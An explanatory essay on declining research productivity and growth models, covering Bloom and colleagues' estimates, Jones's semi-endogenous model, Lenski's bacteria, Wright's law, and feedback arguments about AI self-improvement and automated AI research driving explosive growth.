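The estimate for Moore's law assumes that the number of transistors per chip grew steadily by 35% a year, and it adds up research spending at some 40 chip firms and equipment makers. The effective number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The estimated fall in research productivity depends on whose research is counted. Weighting each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors gives an eightfold fall, while a broad measure gives a 26-fold fall. Counting Intel alone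 gives a 347-fold fall, but Intel's own growth distorts that figure, because the firm did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

US yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Over the four decades from 1969, research on better corn and soybean seed grew about 23-fold. Research productivity fell, but the decline is much smaller if research on herbicides and pesticides, which grew more slowly, is included. With that research included, cotton is the only one of the four crops whose research productivity rose, by 1.3% a year.

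| Case | Research effort rose by a factor of | Research productivity fell by a factor of | Years for it to halve | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930–2015 | 23 | 41 | 13 | 3.4 |
| Moore's law, 1971–2014 | 18 | 18 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Corn, seed research only, 1969–2009 | 23 | 52 | 7 | 7.2 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 5.3 | 12 | 11 | 4.5 |
| Wheat, with crop protection | 2.0 | 3.8 | 21 | 3.7 |
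| New drugs, 1970–2015 | 9 | 5 | 20 | – |
| Heart disease, clinical trials, 1968–2011 | 24 | 25 | 10 | – |
| Firms' sales, three decades | 3.8 | 9.2 | 6 | 1.1 |

The last column, β, measures how fast research gets harder as the technology improves. When the technology level rises by 1%, the growth rate that a given research effort produces falls by β%. Bloom and colleagues estimated β by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of the technology. For chips this is about 7% divided by 35%, or 0.2. For the economy it is about 5% divided by 1.5%, or more than 3.

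Chip research therefore got harder faster per year than research in general, but much more slowly relative to the progress made. With β = 0.2, each doubling of chip density requires about 15% more researchers to maintain the same percentage growth. Density doubled about 21 times in the period, and a 15% increase compounded 21 times roughly matches the observed 18-fold increase in researchers. With β = 3.4, a single doubling of the economy's productivity requires more than ten times as many researchers.

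In medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured output in absolute terms. The number of new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration approved each year stayed about the same, while the drug industry's research effort rose ninefold. Research productivity fell by a factor of 11 by 2007, then partly recovered. For particular diseases, they estimated the years of life saved by lower mortality and divided this by the number of scientific publications on the disease. Each clinical trial publication on cancer corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one by 2006.

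The cancer results depend on the period and on how research effort is measured. Research productivity rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell, so a field may get easier before it gets harder. The decline over the whole period is just 0.6% a year if research effort includes all publications on cancer, not only clinical trials. Publications are a doubtful measure of effort, because scientists who split the same work into more papers would appear to be doing more research.

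For firms, the economists measured output by growth in sales, employment, stock-market value or sales per worker. Research productivity fell by about 9% a year on average across their samples of publicly traded companies. This is the weakest part of the evidence, because a young company's percentage growth usually slows as it gets bigger, whether or not its ideas get worse, and a company can also gain sales by taking customers from a rival. The economists regard the firm data as a complement to the case studies. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bui, 2025), a set of slides on the published article, also reports the article's results for US manufacturing firms, where research productivity fell by 6% a year even when the economists counted scientists directly instead of converting budgets into researchers.

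Different assumptions about wages and duplicated work affect how fast research productivity falls more than whether it falls. In the *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) divide research spending by average national income per person instead of graduate earnings. US research productivity then halves every 16 years instead of 13. If they instead assume that 1% more researchers produce only 0.75% more ideas, because some of the work overlaps, it halves every 17 years.

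### A percentage divided by a headcount

If growth is steady and the number of researchers rises, growth per researcher must fall. Critics have therefore objected that the result is close to arithmetic. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* illustrated the objection with Moore's law. After 25 doublings, the next doubling increases a chip's density from 32 million times the original to 64 million times. According to the commentary, it is not surprising that this takes 25 times as many researchers as the first doubling did.

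Whether research productivity in chipmaking fell or rose depends on the units. Chips gained about 3 million times as many transistors per year in 2014 as in 1971, with 18 times as many researchers. Research productivity fell 18-fold by Bloom and colleagues' measure, but rose about 160,000-fold if we count transistors added per researcher.

An OECD account of the debate gives a similar example from farming. Between 1980 and 2008, US agricultural research stayed roughly constant, and corn yields rose fairly steadily by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year. That increase is 1.5% of a 100-bushel yield but only 1% of a 150-bushel yield. Research productivity therefore fell by a third when measured by percentage growth, even though the same effort kept adding the same number of bushels. Bloom and colleagues measured effort differently, counting only research to raise the yields of a particular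 crop, and for corn that research grew a great deal.

In some cases, progress per researcher declines even when measured in absolute rather than percentage terms. Absolute progress per researcher changes with the technology level to the power 1 − β, so it falls only if β is above 1. At constant effort, 1 − β is the exponent p in the toy equation. For chips, p is 0.8, so absolute progress per researcher rises as the technology improves, but for the whole economy p is about −2.4, so it falls. If productivity tripled while the percentage gain per researcher fell 41-fold, the absolute gain per researcher fell about 14-fold. Corn yields at most doubled over the period of the study, so even with crop protection included, the gain in bushels per researcher fell at least sixfold.

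Even if productivity rises by constant amounts, as Philippon found, each researcher in the economy as a whole would still contribute less than before, because 23 times as many researchers would be producing the same yearly gain. The objection about percentages doesn't apply to medicine, where Bloom and colleagues counted drugs and years of life. The decline there needs another explanation, and Bui mentions tougher drug approval as one possibility.

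Scott Alexander made a related criticism in *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018), arguing that we should by default expect exponentially growing effort to produce constant progress. Otherwise, the huge increase in the number of scientists would have brought absurdly fast progress. If productivity growth had risen from 1.5% a year in proportion to the number of researchers, it would now be about 35% a year. The writer Jason Crawford likewise accepts that ideas get harder to find, but argues that stagnation need not follow, because the resources for finding them can grow too.

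These replies reasonably warn against alarm, but they largely accept the finding. Bloom and colleagues tested whether a constant number of researchers can sustain constant exponential growth, as many economists had assumed in their models. If Alexander's default is right, that assumption is wrong. His default is also too broad to predict much. It fits both chips, where β is 0.2 and doubling the technology requires 15% more researchers, and corn seed, where β is 7.2 and doubling requires about 150 times as many.

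Measurement error is also unlikely to explain the whole decline. If official statistics always understate growth by one percentage point, the trend hardly changes. According to Bui's summary, research effort in these cases typically doubles every 10 to 15 years, so research productivity could have stayed constant only if true growth rates had doubled just as often. The same reasoning limits how much misallocation can explain. Even if the entire slowdown in US productivity growth since the 1930s happened because workers and capital stopped moving to the best firms, research productivity would still have fallen 23-fold.

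### Ideas, patents and growth

Research may produce less growth than it used to because researchers find fewer ideas, or because firms gain less from the ideas they find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) used patents to separate these explanations in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They linked US patents granted since 1977 to Census Bureau records on private firms outside agriculture. Their data show the familiar divergence: research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat.

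They found no general decline in the first step, from research to patents. Patents per dollar of R&D, adjusted for inflation, rose between 1977 and 2017. This ratio fell among publicly traded companies, which many earlier studies relied on, but the number of highly cited patents per dollar rose even there. A firm that raised its R&D by 10% typically obtained 2.6% more patents in the late 1970s and 4.8% more by the 2010s.

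The results differ from those of earlier studies partly because the studies cover different firms. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents, as measured by Kelly and colleagues, fell from 73% to 12%. By the 2010s, firms in information, management and professional services produced about two thirds of these patents, so a study restricted to manufacturing would miss most of the recent ones.

The second step, from patents to growth, did not weaken over four decades either. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker. The growth that firms' own patents don't account for did decline, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas. Regulation or changes in competition could also have contributed, but the study doesn't identify a cause.

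The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because they count ideas differently. In Fort and colleagues' second step, growth depends on the percentage by which a firm's stock of patents rises. A firm with 100 patents needs 10 new ones for a 10% rise, while a firm with 1,000 needs 100. The relationship can therefore stay stable even as each new patent adds less to growth. A rise in patents per dollar is also compatible with any β between 0 and 1, because discoveries per researcher still increase with the stock of knowledge in that range. But if patents are a good measure of ideas, the results conflict with a β as high as 3.4, because each researcher should then be making far fewer discoveries.

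However, patents may not be a good measure, because firms keep some inventions secret and the patent office's standards change. Fort and colleagues tried to deal with this by allowing for changes that affect all firms at once, and by checking citations and breakthroughs as well as patent counts. Their strongest evidence against a collapse in patent quality is that the link between patents and firms' growth has stayed stable. But that link is a correlation, and firms doing well for other reasons may also file more patents.

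Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, measured productivity directly instead of using patents, with Census data on US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018. They found that a given percentage increase in R&D raised a firm's productivity by more than it used to, and that the return on an extra dollar also rose sharply. They concluded that the results of R&D must also be going out of date faster, and found evidence of growing technological rivalry between firms. If a new product keeps its lead for five years instead of ten, a firm has to innovate twice as often to stay ahead. Research can then be profitable for each firm but add little overall, because much of one firm's gain is another's loss. Bloom and colleagues had mentioned the similar possibility that established firms increasingly do research to defend their market position.

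According to Fort and colleagues, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) showed that research productivity also falls when more and more people move from production into research, if those who move later are less suited to it. This decline lasts only while the share of people in research is rising. Dividing research budgets by wages corrects for this decline only to the extent that pay reflects research ability.

The explanations have different implications for future growth. A shortage of easy ideas would persist under any policy, but better competition rules might reduce research that mainly takes business from rivals. The single technologies are better evidence than the national total that each factor meets diminishing returns, because fewer other things affect crop yields or chip density than affect a whole country's productivity.

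### Bacteria in a constant environment

Economists can't hold research effort constant for decades, but an experiment in biology comes close. In 1988, Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single strain. Every day, his laboratory moved 1% of each population to a fresh flask with the same small amount of glucose. The transferred bacteria multiplied a hundredfold before the glucose ran out, which takes about 6.6 doublings, so a year contains about 2,400 generations. The laboratory froze samples every 500 generations so that researchers could later revive the ancestors and grow them in the same flask as their descendants. If the descendants double 1.5 times while the ancestors double once, the descendants' relative fitness is 1.5.

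Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski, in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations* (2013), measured fitness over 50,000 generations. By the end, average fitness was about 1.7, and the populations had made more than half of that gain in the first 10,000 generations. The biologists compared two curves that both slow down over time, where w is relative fitness, t is the number of generations, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each curve:

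- a hyperbola, w = 1 + at/(t + b), which approaches a ceiling of 1 + a
- a power law, w = (bt + 1)^a, which keeps rising without limit

The power law fitted better. When fitted to only the first 20,000 generations, it also predicted the later measurements well, whereas the hyperbola predicted too little improvement. This is good evidence that the bacteria were not close to a ceiling, though there may be a distant one, since cells can't divide infinitely fast.

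The fitted exponent a was roughly 0.1, so each doubling of fitness would require the total number of generations to increase about a thousandfold. For this curve β equals 1/a, or about 10, which is higher than for any technology in the table. The comparison is loose because fitness here is a ratio of growth rates, not an amount of output.

The slowdown has several causes. Mutations with large benefits tend to spread first, much as people make the easy improvements first. A given mutation also tends to help a well-adapted cell less than a poorly adapted one. And because these bacteria don't exchange genes, helpful mutations that arise in different cells compete. When the descendants of one cell take over, the other mutation is lost, much as effort is wasted when research is duplicated.

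The slowdown in the flasks was so strong partly because the number of attempts at improvement stayed about the same. The daily glucose limits each population to a few hundred million cells, so bacteria with a constant mutation rate produce about the same number of new mutations every day. Fitter bacteria only use up the glucose sooner, whereas a more productive economy can pay for more researchers, who make more attempts at improvement.

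Two developments partly relaxed these limits. Several populations evolved much higher mutation rates, which gave them more chances of a beneficial mutation in each generation, and they gained fitness somewhat faster than the others. After about 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical that had been in every flask from the start but that *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. That population then grew several-fold.

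## How growth stays exponential while research gets harder

Progress slowed sharply in Lenski's bacteria, which had a constant supply of new mutations, but productivity growth slowed much less in the United States, where the number of researchers kept rising. *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) proposed a model in which growing research effort offsets the growing difficulty of research. Growth in this model comes from research, but its long-run rate depends on factors the model takes as given, such as population growth. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth.

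### Jones's equation

The model adds research effort, L, to the toy equation:

dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

As before, A is the level of technology and β measures how fast research gets harder. The exponent λ is the percentage by which research output rises when researchers add 1% more effort in parallel, and it is below 1 when they duplicate each other's work. If L is constant, the equation reduces to the toy equation with p = 1 − β.

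Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g = L^λ · A^(−β). Suppose research effort grows at the rate n. Then L^λ grows at the rate λn, which pushes g up, while A^(−β) shrinks at the rate βg, which pulls g down. Together these give

dg/dt = g(λn − βg)

so the growth rate stops changing when g = λn/β.

With λ = 1, β = 3 and n = 4%, which are close to the figures for the US economy since the 1930s, growth settles at about 1.3% a year. If growth is 3%, research gets 9% harder each year while effort rises by only 4%, so the growth rate shrinks by about a twentieth a year. If growth is 0.5%, research gets only 1.5% harder each year, so the growth rate rises. Growth moves back toward 1.3% in both cases because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while research effort keeps growing at 4% a year.

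| Growth rate at the start | Yearly growth of research effort | After 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 1.8% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| 1.3% | 4% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.5% | 4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| 1.3% | none | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The 1.3% figure doesn't confirm the model, because Bloom and colleagues estimated β from the same growth rates that the formula then returns. Better evidence is that research effort rose enormously while growth did not.

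In the last row of the table, the number of researchers stays constant. The equation then becomes dg/dt = −βg², with solution g = g0/(1 + βg0t), where g0 is the starting growth rate and t is the number of years. Starting from 1.3%, the growth rate halves in about 26 years and takes another 51 years to halve again. After a century, technology is 1.7 times its starting level, compared with 3.7 times if growth had stayed at 1.3%.

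Even chips, with a β of only 0.2, would have slowed without more researchers. If the industry had kept its research effort at the 1971 level, the formula implies that growth in transistors per chip would have dropped from 35% a year to about 9% by 2014, and the number per chip would have risen about a thousandfold instead of three-million-fold.

The total number of researchers matters in this model, rather than researchers per head, because any number of people can use the same idea. Jones compares computers with software. A million workers need a million computers, but someone only has to write a spreadsheet program once. A larger population can support more researchers, whose ideas benefit everyone. For the same reason, the formula doesn't apply to individual countries. Singapore grows mostly by using ideas from elsewhere, so its own population growth is a poor guide to its prospects.

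### What happens to the knife-edge

In the toy equation, growth was exponential only if p was exactly 1. But if research effort grows exponentially, long-run growth is exponential for any p below 1. For example, if effort grows by 4% a year and λ = 1, long-run growth is 20% a year with β = 0.2, 4% with β = 1, and 0.6% with β = 7.

If β is zero, so that research doesn't get harder, the growth rate keeps rising by 4% a year. If β is negative, growth is explosive. So in an economy with ever more researchers, diminishing returns keep growth from accelerating.

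Growth in this model also returns to its long-run rate after a disturbance. A five-year freeze on research hiring would lower growth from 1.3% to 1.1%. Doubling the number of researchers overnight would double the growth rate, but growth would then drift back to 1.3%, leaving technology about 26% more advanced than it would otherwise have been. The speed of the return depends on β. Jones calculates that growth of 2% takes 14 years to fall halfway to a long-run rate of 1% if β is 3, but 203 years if β is 0.2. Growth in a field with a low β can therefore look steady for decades while it is far from its long-run rate.

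This removes the need for an exact balance between feedback and difficulty, but it doesn't explain why research effort should grow exponentially. Rising incomes alone are not enough, because if research budgets and researchers' pay both rise by 2% a year, the budget always pays for the same number of researchers.

Better education doesn't solve the problem either. If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5% more productive, twenty years make them about 2.7 times as productive, but the next generation gets only the same gain from its own twenty years. For education to produce exponential growth, a student whose parents had twice as much knowledge and skill would have to learn twice as much per hour. Jones finds essentially no evidence for that.

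Jones's own answer is population growth. Population has grown, and it grows in proportion to its size because people, like bacteria, reproduce. No comparable mechanism makes knowledge or machines grow in exact proportion to their existing stock. But parents can choose to have fewer children, so biology explains why population growth depends on population size better than it explains why the growth rate, n, would stay constant.

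The American record is also a poor example of the model's long-run state. Jones divides the roughly 2% annual growth in income per person since 1950 as follows:

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Larger share of people working in research | 0.7 |
| More education | 0.5 |
| Better allocation of workers and capital | 0.3 |
| Population growth, which adds researchers | 0.3 |
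| Larger share of people in work | 0.2 |

Only population growth can continue indefinitely. The other sources have limits, because time in school can't exceed a lifetime and the share of people who work can't exceed 100%. Jones presents the calculation as rough. The figure for better allocation is a guess based on studies of falling discrimination, and the split between research share and population depends on an assumed link between research effort and income.

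If the accounting is roughly right, growth stayed near 2% for decades because several temporary sources happened to add up to about the same total. Growth was also only roughly steady over the longer record. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2002) puts US growth at 1.75% a year from 1870 to 1929 and 1.95% from 1950 to 1994. The model explains why steady growth didn't require returns to knowledge to take an exact value, but not why the temporary sources replaced one another so smoothly.

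### "Either flatline or blow up"

The argument that a self-improving AI would be unlikely to progress gradually relies on the same knife-edge. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrated it with a bond. If the owner spends the interest, the bond pays the same amount every year, and the total received grows in a straight line. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, the total grows exponentially. Yudkowsky described recursion as replacing y = f(t), where progress depends on time, with dy/dt = f(y), where the speed of progress depends on how much has already happened. An AI that redesigns itself would move from the first equation to the second, because each improvement would also improve the designer.

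Yudkowsky gave two examples of such loops dying out. An optimizing compiler, which makes other programs run faster, can speed itself up once by processing its own code, but it never improves again. Eurisko, an early AI program that could modify its own rules of thumb, made some useful changes and then ran out of them. A small difference can determine whether a loop dies out or grows. A nuclear chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.9994 more on average, and grows if each leads to 1.0006. Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving system "should either flatline or blow up".

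The argument's two premises are that the speed of improvement depends only on the system's own level, and that the feedback is unlikely to have exactly the strength that produces exponential growth. The first premise fails for most technologies, because much of the effort that improves them comes from outside. When that outside effort grows exponentially, any positive β leads to steady growth, so the feedback doesn't need to have one exact strength.

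In the comments on a follow-up post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky considered two explanations of Moore's law. Faster chips might speed up chip research, creating a strong feedback loop. Or customers might value computing power by its logarithm, so that Intel spends just enough to achieve a certain percentage improvement. The second explanation fits the 18-fold rise in research effort better, because a strong loop should have made such a rise unnecessary.

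The loop does exist, however. A commenter named Jed, who had worked at Intel, estimated that the time to design a chip depends almost proportionally on computing power. He was much less sure about manufacturing, which requires many physical experiments.

Yudkowsky's second premise matters when a system supplies its own research effort. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord describes AI research labour, L, as computing power multiplied by the AI's efficiency, A. If computing power is constant, L rises in proportion to A, and the exponent on A in Jones's equation becomes 1 + λ − β. Growth is then exponential only if β exactly equals λ, which is the knife-edge condition again. With λ = 1, the growth rate falls over time if β is 3, and A reaches infinity in finite time if β is 0.2.

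Yudkowsky's own evidence for high returns came from evolution. Natural selection exerted roughly constant pressure on hominid brains, yet the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it. Yudkowsky read this as linear or slightly accelerating progress. In Jones's equation, linear progress from constant effort means β = 1. If the output is then fed back in with λ = 1, growth is exactly exponential, as with the bond, and any acceleration beyond that leads to an explosion. But brain quality has no natural unit, so we can hardly use this evidence to distinguish a β of 0.9 from a β of 1.1.

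One reader of *Hard takeoff* objected that in the equation dy/dt = m·y, the number m can take any value, so there is no special keyhole. That is true of m, but the equation gives exponential growth only because the exponent of y is exactly 1. Phil, the reader who had questioned Yudkowsky's confidence, made the stronger objection that people would do the work of improving the AI for years, and that even afterwards it would depend on the human economy for parts. If β is above λ and these outside inputs make computing power grow at a steady rate, growth again settles at a steady rate.

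Growth also looks exponential for longer in slow systems than in fast ones. Suppose β exceeds λ by 0.1 and computing power is constant. The growth rate then halves once A has risen about a thousandfold. In a system that starts at 10% a year, this takes a century, and people watching for a decade or two would probably call the growth exponential. In a system that starts a hundred times faster, it takes one year. This supports the more modest version of Yudkowsky's claim, which he gave in the comments, that an AI would miss the "human timescale keyhole".

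### Costs that fall with production

A similar result holds for the cost of individual products. In 1936, the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of an aircraft falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever built doubles. This pattern, now called Wright's law, appears in many industries. Cost is proportional to Q^(−w), where Q is cumulative production. If each doubling of Q cuts the cost by 20%, w is about 0.32.

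A factory that makes the same number of units every year cuts its costs more and more slowly, because each doubling of its cumulative production takes twice as long as the last. But if cumulative production grows by 20% a year, the cost per unit falls by about 6% a year. Although each 20% cut requires twice as much production as the one before, the cuts come at regular intervals because production grows exponentially. This is Jones's equation with yearly production as the effort, λ = 1, and β = 1/w, which is about 3.1 here.

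Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that if Wright's law holds and production grows exponentially, costs fall exponentially over time, as in Moore's law. In 2013, Béla Nagy and colleagues tested this in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, using data on the cost and production of 62 technologies. They used the data up to a given year to forecast later costs with several proposed laws, then compared the errors. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Production tended to grow exponentially, so the two laws made nearly the same predictions.

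That also makes it hard to tell why costs fall. Firms may learn to cut costs as they produce more, or costs may fall for other reasons and lead people to buy more. If costs and production both change exponentially, the data will fit Wright's law either way. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need cases where production suddenly speeds up or stops.

Lower costs also increase sales, and the extra production lowers costs further. With w at 0.32, however, sales would have to rise by about 3.1% for every 1% fall in cost for this loop alone to keep costs falling exponentially. If sales rise less than that, a steady fall in costs also depends on other sources of demand, such as population growth, rising incomes or new uses.

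### Is productivity growth exponential at all?

Philippon claims that productivity grows by constant amounts, not by the constant percentages that Jones's model is meant to explain. In his simplest test, he fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to US total factor productivity from 1947 to 1983, then extended both to 2019. Both fit the early years about equally well, but afterwards productivity stayed close to the straight line and fell far below the exponential. With productivity in 1947 set to 1, it rose by about 0.0245 each year, which was 2.5% growth at first but only about 1% after sixty years. On this view, US productivity growth appears to slow because economists measure steady gains as percentages of a rising total.

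Jones, López-Salido and Philippon compared the two models more formally in *Is Growth Additive?* (2026). (This is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board, not Charles Jones.) They gave the straight-line model only a 10% initial chance of being the better one, then updated this based on how well each model predicted productivity ten years ahead. With data up to 1960, the comparison was largely inconclusive. From about 1980 the probability was close to 100%, apart from a dip in the 2000s. The straight-line model also did better for most of the 23 countries in their main dataset, and for Korea and Taiwan. Ireland, where GDP is a poor guide to national income, was an exception, and the result for China was ambiguous.

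The result depends partly on the units, though. As *Is growth linear, not exponential?* explains, economists don't measure total factor productivity directly, but calculate it as the growth left over after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour. They can treat technology as multiplying total output or as multiplying labour alone. If capital receives 30% of income, switching to the labour-only version raises the index to the power 1.43. Exponential growth stays exponential after this change, at a different rate, but a straight line becomes a curve. Philippon tried both scales, with and without gains from education, and found two different versions of additive growth equally plausible. The data are therefore better evidence for a falling percentage rate than for an exact straight line.

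The straight line also has to bend at certain dates. In Callum Jones and colleagues' estimates, the yearly gain in productivity more than tripled between the 1920s and 1950. If the earlier yearly gain had continued, productivity in 2020 would have been about 3.6 times its 1890 level. Exponential growth at the earlier rate of about 1.5% would have made it seven times as high, and it actually rose to about eight times. Neither model predicted the change, but the exponential comes closer over the whole period. Philippon links such breaks to technologies with many uses, such as electricity, and accepts that the breaks account for most of the upward curve in the long-run record.

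Jones and colleagues infer from the straight line that β is close to 1 for the whole economy. That would follow if research effort had been constant, but the number of researchers rose 23-fold, which would make β nearly 4. They consider research data unreliable because much innovation takes place outside formal research. This is a fair reason to doubt the exact value of β, but the data would have to be very inaccurate to account for a 23-fold increase.

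Additive growth can also occur in Charles Jones's model. With λ = 1 and β = 3, productivity rises in a straight line if the growth of research effort slows from 5% to 2% a year while productivity growth slows from 2.5% to 1%. Economists would need good records of research effort to distinguish this from progress that is inherently additive.

Philippon also offered a thought experiment against exponential growth. If the productivity boom of the 1930s had happened twenty years earlier, an exponential model implies that US output would now be about twice as high, while the additive model implies it would be about 15% higher. Philippon finds the doubling implausible. This is a good objection to models in which β is zero, because in them a head start multiplies all later progress. In Jones's model, however, a more advanced economy faces harder research problems, so the advantage from an early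 boom shrinks over time.

Callum Jones and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out growth that curves upwards more gently than an exponential. The postwar evidence is strong enough to reject a constant percentage growth rate for US productivity, though income per person has grown at a more nearly constant rate.

### When research staff grow more slowly

If growth in research effort slows from 4% to 1% a year, the long-run growth rate in the earlier example falls from 1.3% to 0.33%. Growth takes about 22 years to get halfway to the lower rate. Jones's accounting for the United States similarly implies that income per person would grow by only about a third of a percent a year if the labour force grew by 1% a year and every temporary source of growth reached its ceiling.

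With a constant number of researchers, technology keeps improving without limit, though ever more slowly. But if technology is growing at 1.3% a year and the number of researchers starts to fall by 0.5% a year, technology approaches a ceiling at about twice its current level, because each generation of researchers is smaller and faces harder problems.

This ceiling depends on the number of researchers, which can rise for a long time while the population falls. If 1% of people work in research and that share grows by 2% a year, it takes 115 years to reach 10%. Jones also points to the many talented people in China and India who had little chance to become researchers, and to the barriers that kept women from becoming inventors. Removing such obstacles would speed up growth for decades, though not forever. Machines that replace people in research could do more, because the supply of researchers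 would no longer depend on the population.

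## How feedback adds up when many factors improve one another

Jones's equation describes one technology and the people who work on it, but few technologies improve alone. Engineers design a new computer chip with software that runs on existing chips. Factories make the chip with machine tools whose controllers contain older chips, and the staff who run those tools learned on earlier generations. In his exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky gave similar examples, such as theorem-proving software that helps people design chips, and thought that some of the ways computers help improve computers come close to a repeatable cycle.

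Chips, design software, machine tools and skilled staff are coevolving factors, meaning that how each improves depends on the state of the others. Institutions and stocks of capital can be coevolving factors too. Each factor may get harder to improve as it advances, while advances in the others make improving it easier. Whether the whole group speeds up depends on the relative strength of these two effects.

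### A model with two factors

Take two factors, say chips and design software, with levels A1 and A2. Each follows Jones's equation, with one extra term for the help it gets from the other. Their growth rates are

g1 = L1^λ · A1^(−β1) · A2^(s12)

g2 = L2^λ · A2^(−β2) · A1^(s21)

The exponent s12 measures how much software contributes to progress in chips. If software gets 1% better, a given research effort makes chips improve s12% faster. The exponent s21 measures how much chips contribute to progress in software.

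Suppose both research staffs stay the same size, and software becomes 1% better than it would otherwise have been. Chip research speeds up by s12%, so chips become better than they would have been too. But better chips are harder to improve, and the extra speed disappears once chips are s12/β1 percent ahead. In the same way, each 1% gain in chips eventually puts software a further s21/β2 percent ahead. One trip round the loop therefore turns a 1% gain in software into a further gain of (s12·s21)/(β1·β2) percent.

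If that figure is below 1, each trip adds less than the one before and the gains shrink toward zero. If it is above 1, each trip adds more. So without growing inputs from outside, growth can keep accelerating only if s12·s21 exceeds β1·β2.

Both factors must improve each other for this to happen. If better chips improve farming but better farming does nothing for chips, one of the two exponents is zero, and so is their product. The threshold the product must exceed also depends heavily on which factors are in the loop. If two technologies both have β = 3, roughly the figure for the whole US economy, the product must exceed 9. If one of them is instead chips, with β = 0.2, the product only has to exceed 0.6.

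Now let both research staffs grow at a rate n. If the two factors are alike, with the same β and the same s, growth settles at

g = λn/(β − s)

If β = 1, λ = 1 and research staffs grow by 2% a year, growth is 2% a year when the factors don't help each other, 4% when s = 0.5 and 20% when s = 0.9. Mutual help raises the long-run growth rate more steeply as s approaches the threshold of 1, but below the threshold growth remains exponential.

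Growth takes a long time to reach the new rate. The table shows what happens after two factors that each grow at 2% begin to improve each other.

| s | Growth rate after 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 2.9% | 3.5% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 3.1% | 4.6% | 9.0% | 20% |
| 1.0 | 3.3% | 5.4% | 14.8% | rises without limit |
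| 1.1 | 3.5% | 6.6% | 41% | infinite in year 120 |

With s = 0.9, the growth rate rises for well over a century and then levels off. After the first fifty years it has more than doubled and is still rising, much as it would be with s = 1.1. A rising growth rate is therefore weak evidence that a system has passed the threshold, because the system may only be moving from one exponential rate to a higher one.

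Without growth in research staff, the growth rates of the same systems change slowly. A growth rate that starts at 2% falls to 1.7% after a century if s = 0.9 and rises to 2.5% if s = 1.1. It takes 500 years to halve in the first case and 500 years to become infinite in the second. A group of factors slightly above or below the threshold can therefore appear to grow exponentially for as long as anyone has kept records.

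### Many weak links

Real economies have far more than two factors, and although most pairs probably affect each other only slightly, these effects can add up. Suppose ten factors all have β = 1, and each helps each of the other nine with s = 0.1. Each factor then receives total help of 0.9, and with research staffs growing at 2% a year, growth again settles at 20%. With nine such factors, growth would settle at 10%, so the tenth doubles the growth rate, and an eleventh would bring the group to the threshold.

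The number of factors matters less than how much of each one's progress comes from the others. Any economy would explode once it had enough different technologies if new factors left the old links as strong as before. But a chipmaker with twenty kinds of suppliers probably depends less on each of them than a chipmaker with ten does. If total help stays at 0.9 however many factors provide it, growth stays at 20%.

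When the links differ in strength, the test uses a table with one entry for each pair of factors. Each entry is the help one factor gets from another, divided by the β of the factor being helped. The table's largest eigenvalue measures how much a gain grows or shrinks, on average, each time it passes along a link. If the eigenvalue is below 1, the system needs growing outside inputs to sustain exponential growth, and if it is above 1, growth accelerates by itself. For two factors, this is the same condition as before.

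### A network of research sectors

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to an economy in which AI does some of the work. Its model is semi-endogenous, like Jones's, but has several research sectors that raise one another's productivity. Automation connects them through two feedback loops. In the technological loop, better algorithms and better chips provide more AI labour, which does more research on algorithms and chips. In the economic loop, AI labour raises output, and people invest part of the extra output in more computing power, which provides more AI labour. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

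Applying this condition requires knowing labour's share of income, how fast research gets harder in each sector, and the share of each sector's tasks that machines do. In a column on the paper, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the economists report that it would be enough for explosive growth if machines took over 13% of the tasks in every sector.

A simplified calculation with round numbers shows how the threshold can be so low. Suppose machines do a share f of the tasks in every sector, and the amount of AI labour rises by 1%. Total human and machine labour then rises by f percent, in research as well as in production. If λ = 1, the extra research effort eventually makes each technology f/β percent better. That is 5f percent for chips, with β = 0.2, and f percent for AI software, assuming β = 1. Research on everything else, with β = 3, raises general productivity by f/3 percent.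 If labour earns 60% of income, this raises output by about 0.6f percent once people have invested in more equipment. The additional labour in production raises output by another f percent. AI labour depends on the quality of chips and software and on how much computing power people can pay for, so all four gains increase it further.

| Where machines do a share f of the tasks | Further gain in AI labour from a gain of 1% |
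|---|---|
| Chip research | 5f |
| AI software research | f |
| Production of goods and services | f |
| Other research | 0.6f |
| Everywhere | 7.6f |

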